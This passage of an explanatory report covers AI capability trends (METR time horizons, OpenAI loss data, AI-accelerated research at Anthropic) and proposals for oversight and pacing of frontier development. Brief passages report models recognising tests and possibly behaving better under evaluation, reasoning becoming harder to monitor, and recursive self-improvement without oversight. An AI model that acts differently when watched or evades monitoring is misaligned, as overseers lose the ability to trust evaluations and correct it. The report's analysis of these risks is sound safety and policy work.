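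Overseers can take little comfort in the fact that AI agents' judgment lags behind their other abilities. Developers can quickly train an agent to break into locked systems because success is easy to check, but checking whether the agent was right to try is much harder.

### How solid the trend is

Two independent analyses tested METR's statistics in late 2026. One of them, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time.

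A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. This affects how people should interpret the early part of the trend, when models such as GPT-4 had horizons of only a few minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler calculated how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

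These results are consistent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, though it shifts the date when a system reaches a given level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by more than four months. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR's most skilled testers had attempted the hardest tasks, which could distort the growth rate.

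*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that Celsius does, where one extra degree is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. An exponential curve on METR's chart therefore doesn't prove that general ability is growing exponentially. A firm can still use the time horizon to estimate how much finished work someone will have to review, since that depends on task length.

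### A second measure that bends upwards

Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

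In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own projects. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

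This doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster than before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, and the slope before February was unusually shallow. The recent decline might not last once the company has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power.

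The measurement also has weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were similar, despite nearly three years of visible progress between them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

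Broad indices of ability also don't show the sudden bend in 2026 that appears in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which might explain the difference. METR described this as a hypothesis that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

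### AI that speeds up AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

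Better designs do not guarantee an explosion, as a simple model shows. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is below 1, the total time for all later doublings, however many there are, stays under

12 / (1 − k) months.

If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, the whole series would take two years with k at 0.5 and ten years with k at 0.9. With k above 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. Better AI lowers k by speeding up research, while running out of easy ideas raises it. Physical limits would eventually end the series.

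The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, its main estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. This surprised experienced forecasters such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

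In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra worked out what a doubling of overall progress would require of researchers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. If the two had contributed equally, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
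2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or ninefold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the same pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

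Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra warns that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

By the same arithmetic, each tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a limited amount, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. If labour rose another tenfold, to 100 times its original level, methods would improve 10 times as fast as at the start and overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

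The doubling at Anthropic also has a rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-time boost from reasoning training at different times, in which case neither would necessarily speed up again.

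Data from the research group Epoch AI support part of this account. The best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress didn't accelerate on one test that gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, perhaps because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute with the published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Overseers have to plan for the possibility that progress will speed up again, even if a one-time boost is the better explanation.

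### Trust that outlives the model

Fast progress causes trouble for users because they continue to trust an agent based on how an earlier model performed. An agent usually keeps its name, icon and access to the user's accounts when its developer changes the underlying model. The Beta model of trust counts the new model's successes and failures in the same tally as the old model's.

Suppose a user has seen 1,000 harmless actions by an old model. The new model gets 2 per cent of actions wrong, and the user notices all four mistakes in its first 200. A user who combines the two records, starting with no prior opinion, expects a failure rate of

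(4 + 1) / (1,200 + 2) ≈ 0.4 per cent,

which is a fifth of the true rate. Someone who counted only the new model's actions would expect 2.5 per cent. Throwing away the old record has a cost too, since a new model usually resembles its predecessor and may well be better. If the user gives the old record a tenth of its weight, the estimate is 1.7 per cent.

An older model's track record is least useful for judging the risk of rare, severe failures. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At 20 actions a day, a user would have seen about 1,500 actions by Opus 4.5 by then. Ruling out a severe harm rate of one in 1,000 actions with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 actions without a severe harm, twice as many as the user would have seen.

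Users also give better models harder tasks. Someone who has watched an agent answer emails for a year may let its successor negotiate a lease, even though the agent's record includes nothing similar. It would make sense for an agent to go back to asking for approval before irreversible actions whenever its model changes, and to phase this out only as the new model builds its own record.

Permissions also go out of date as models improve. Many users of Claude Code had a rule that let it run any program in a language such as Python. With a model that can complete what takes a person an hour to program, this rule covers small scripts. If the rule stays in place, a later model could use it to build and run in one go what would take a person a week, which is a greater risk than the user agreed to.

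Laws change even more slowly. The EU has postponed its human oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. In that time, the horizon would grow nearly fivefold if it doubles every seven months, or about 22-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Article 14's general wording may remain suitable, since a person will still need to be able to stop the system, but detailed technical standards written for the systems of 2026 may become outdated.

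People are running out of tests that could warn them about these changes. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and must keep designing harder tasks. Models are also learning to recognise tests. In a note of 16 November 2026, METR describes how AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake or too tempting. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor, which makes it harder to notice if they behave better in tests than elsewhere.

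### Dates and thresholds

A safeguard can follow the calendar, such as an annual review of what an agent may do. It can also start when a system reaches a certain ability, such as a review each time the horizon has grown fourfold. This table shows how the two kinds of review perform at different speeds:

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the horizon between annual reviews | 3.3 times | 10 times |
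| Time between reviews at each fourfold rise | 14 months | About 7 months |
| How early or late such a review could be if the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 8 months | 4 months |

An annual review is easy to plan and hard to dispute, but it allows three times as much change between reviews if progress follows the faster trend. Reviews triggered by measured ability adjust to the pace of progress, but they depend on good measurement, and the error in the last row is more than half the time between reviews.

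Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to tell when a system has crossed a threshold. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times is consistent with either conclusion, and Anthropic holds the data that might settle the question.

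The two kinds of safeguard work better together. A firm could review its agents after a fourfold rise or after six months, whichever comes first. It could also assume that a system has crossed a threshold when the tests are inconclusive. Under a rule that required extra review above 24 hours, for example, Opus 4.6 would get the review because its margin of error extended to 66 hours. This assumption would sometimes lead to unnecessary checks, but it would give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

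A threshold also has to leave enough time to act. If a company needs three months to build a monitor for a new ability, a warning on the day the ability appears comes three months late. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the company would have to set its threshold at about 56 per cent of the level it is worried about. Wiener's condition about noticing, deciding and stopping in time applies here to institutions.

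### Proposals to pace development

If oversight can't keep up with AI, developers could slow AI down until it can. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do this when he published the company's loss data. According to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

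This plan is attractive because it ties the pace of development to how quickly researchers learn to monitor models, rather than to fixed dates. Limiting loss also makes sense, because OpenAI's researchers had found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. A limit on computing power alone would miss efficiency improvements that let developers train a stronger model with the same hardware.

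Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, without human oversight. But he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to improve its models. For example, a limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have done little to stop o3. Citing Anthropic's reply, Lorica adds that a limit would give companies an incentive to use reinforcement learning, although it has alignment problems of its own.

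Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. Progress would then come in jumps rather than steadily, which would be harder for overseers to follow. Mowshowitz also notes that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so the same loss can mean different things at different companies. Limits could still work if each company measured its new models against its own earlier ones.

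These objections count against using loss as the only limit, and Pachocki's plan already allows for other measurements. The milestone for monitoring is harder to measure. A company can calculate loss to several decimal places, but nobody has a comparable number for how well people understand a model. If each company decided for itself when it had reached the milestone, commercial pressure could lower the standard.

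Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require leading companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

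The wait combines both kinds of safeguard, since it starts when ability rises and ends after a set number of days. In 60 to 90 days, METR could run several rounds of one- to two-week tests. A deeper investigation might take too long, since METR's work on Anthropic took a few months. A fixed wait also provides less safety as research speeds up. If Cotra's estimate is right and AI lets researchers work ten times as fast, a company could use the models it already has to do 600 days of research at the ordinary pace during a 60-day wait. Overseers could also use AI to work faster, but only as far as they can trust it to check other AI.

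Amodei's plan also drew political opposition. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some force because large companies can afford mandatory assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few small companies can train.

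A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong. A mandatory wait would burden the leading company too, by delaying its next model. A better test is who controls the evidence. If a company can set the limit, measure its own models and redact the results, the public has to take its word that the wait was long enough. If evaluators could publish their main measurements without the company's consent, it would be easier to judge whether the pacing is right and whether the rule serves the company at the public's expense.
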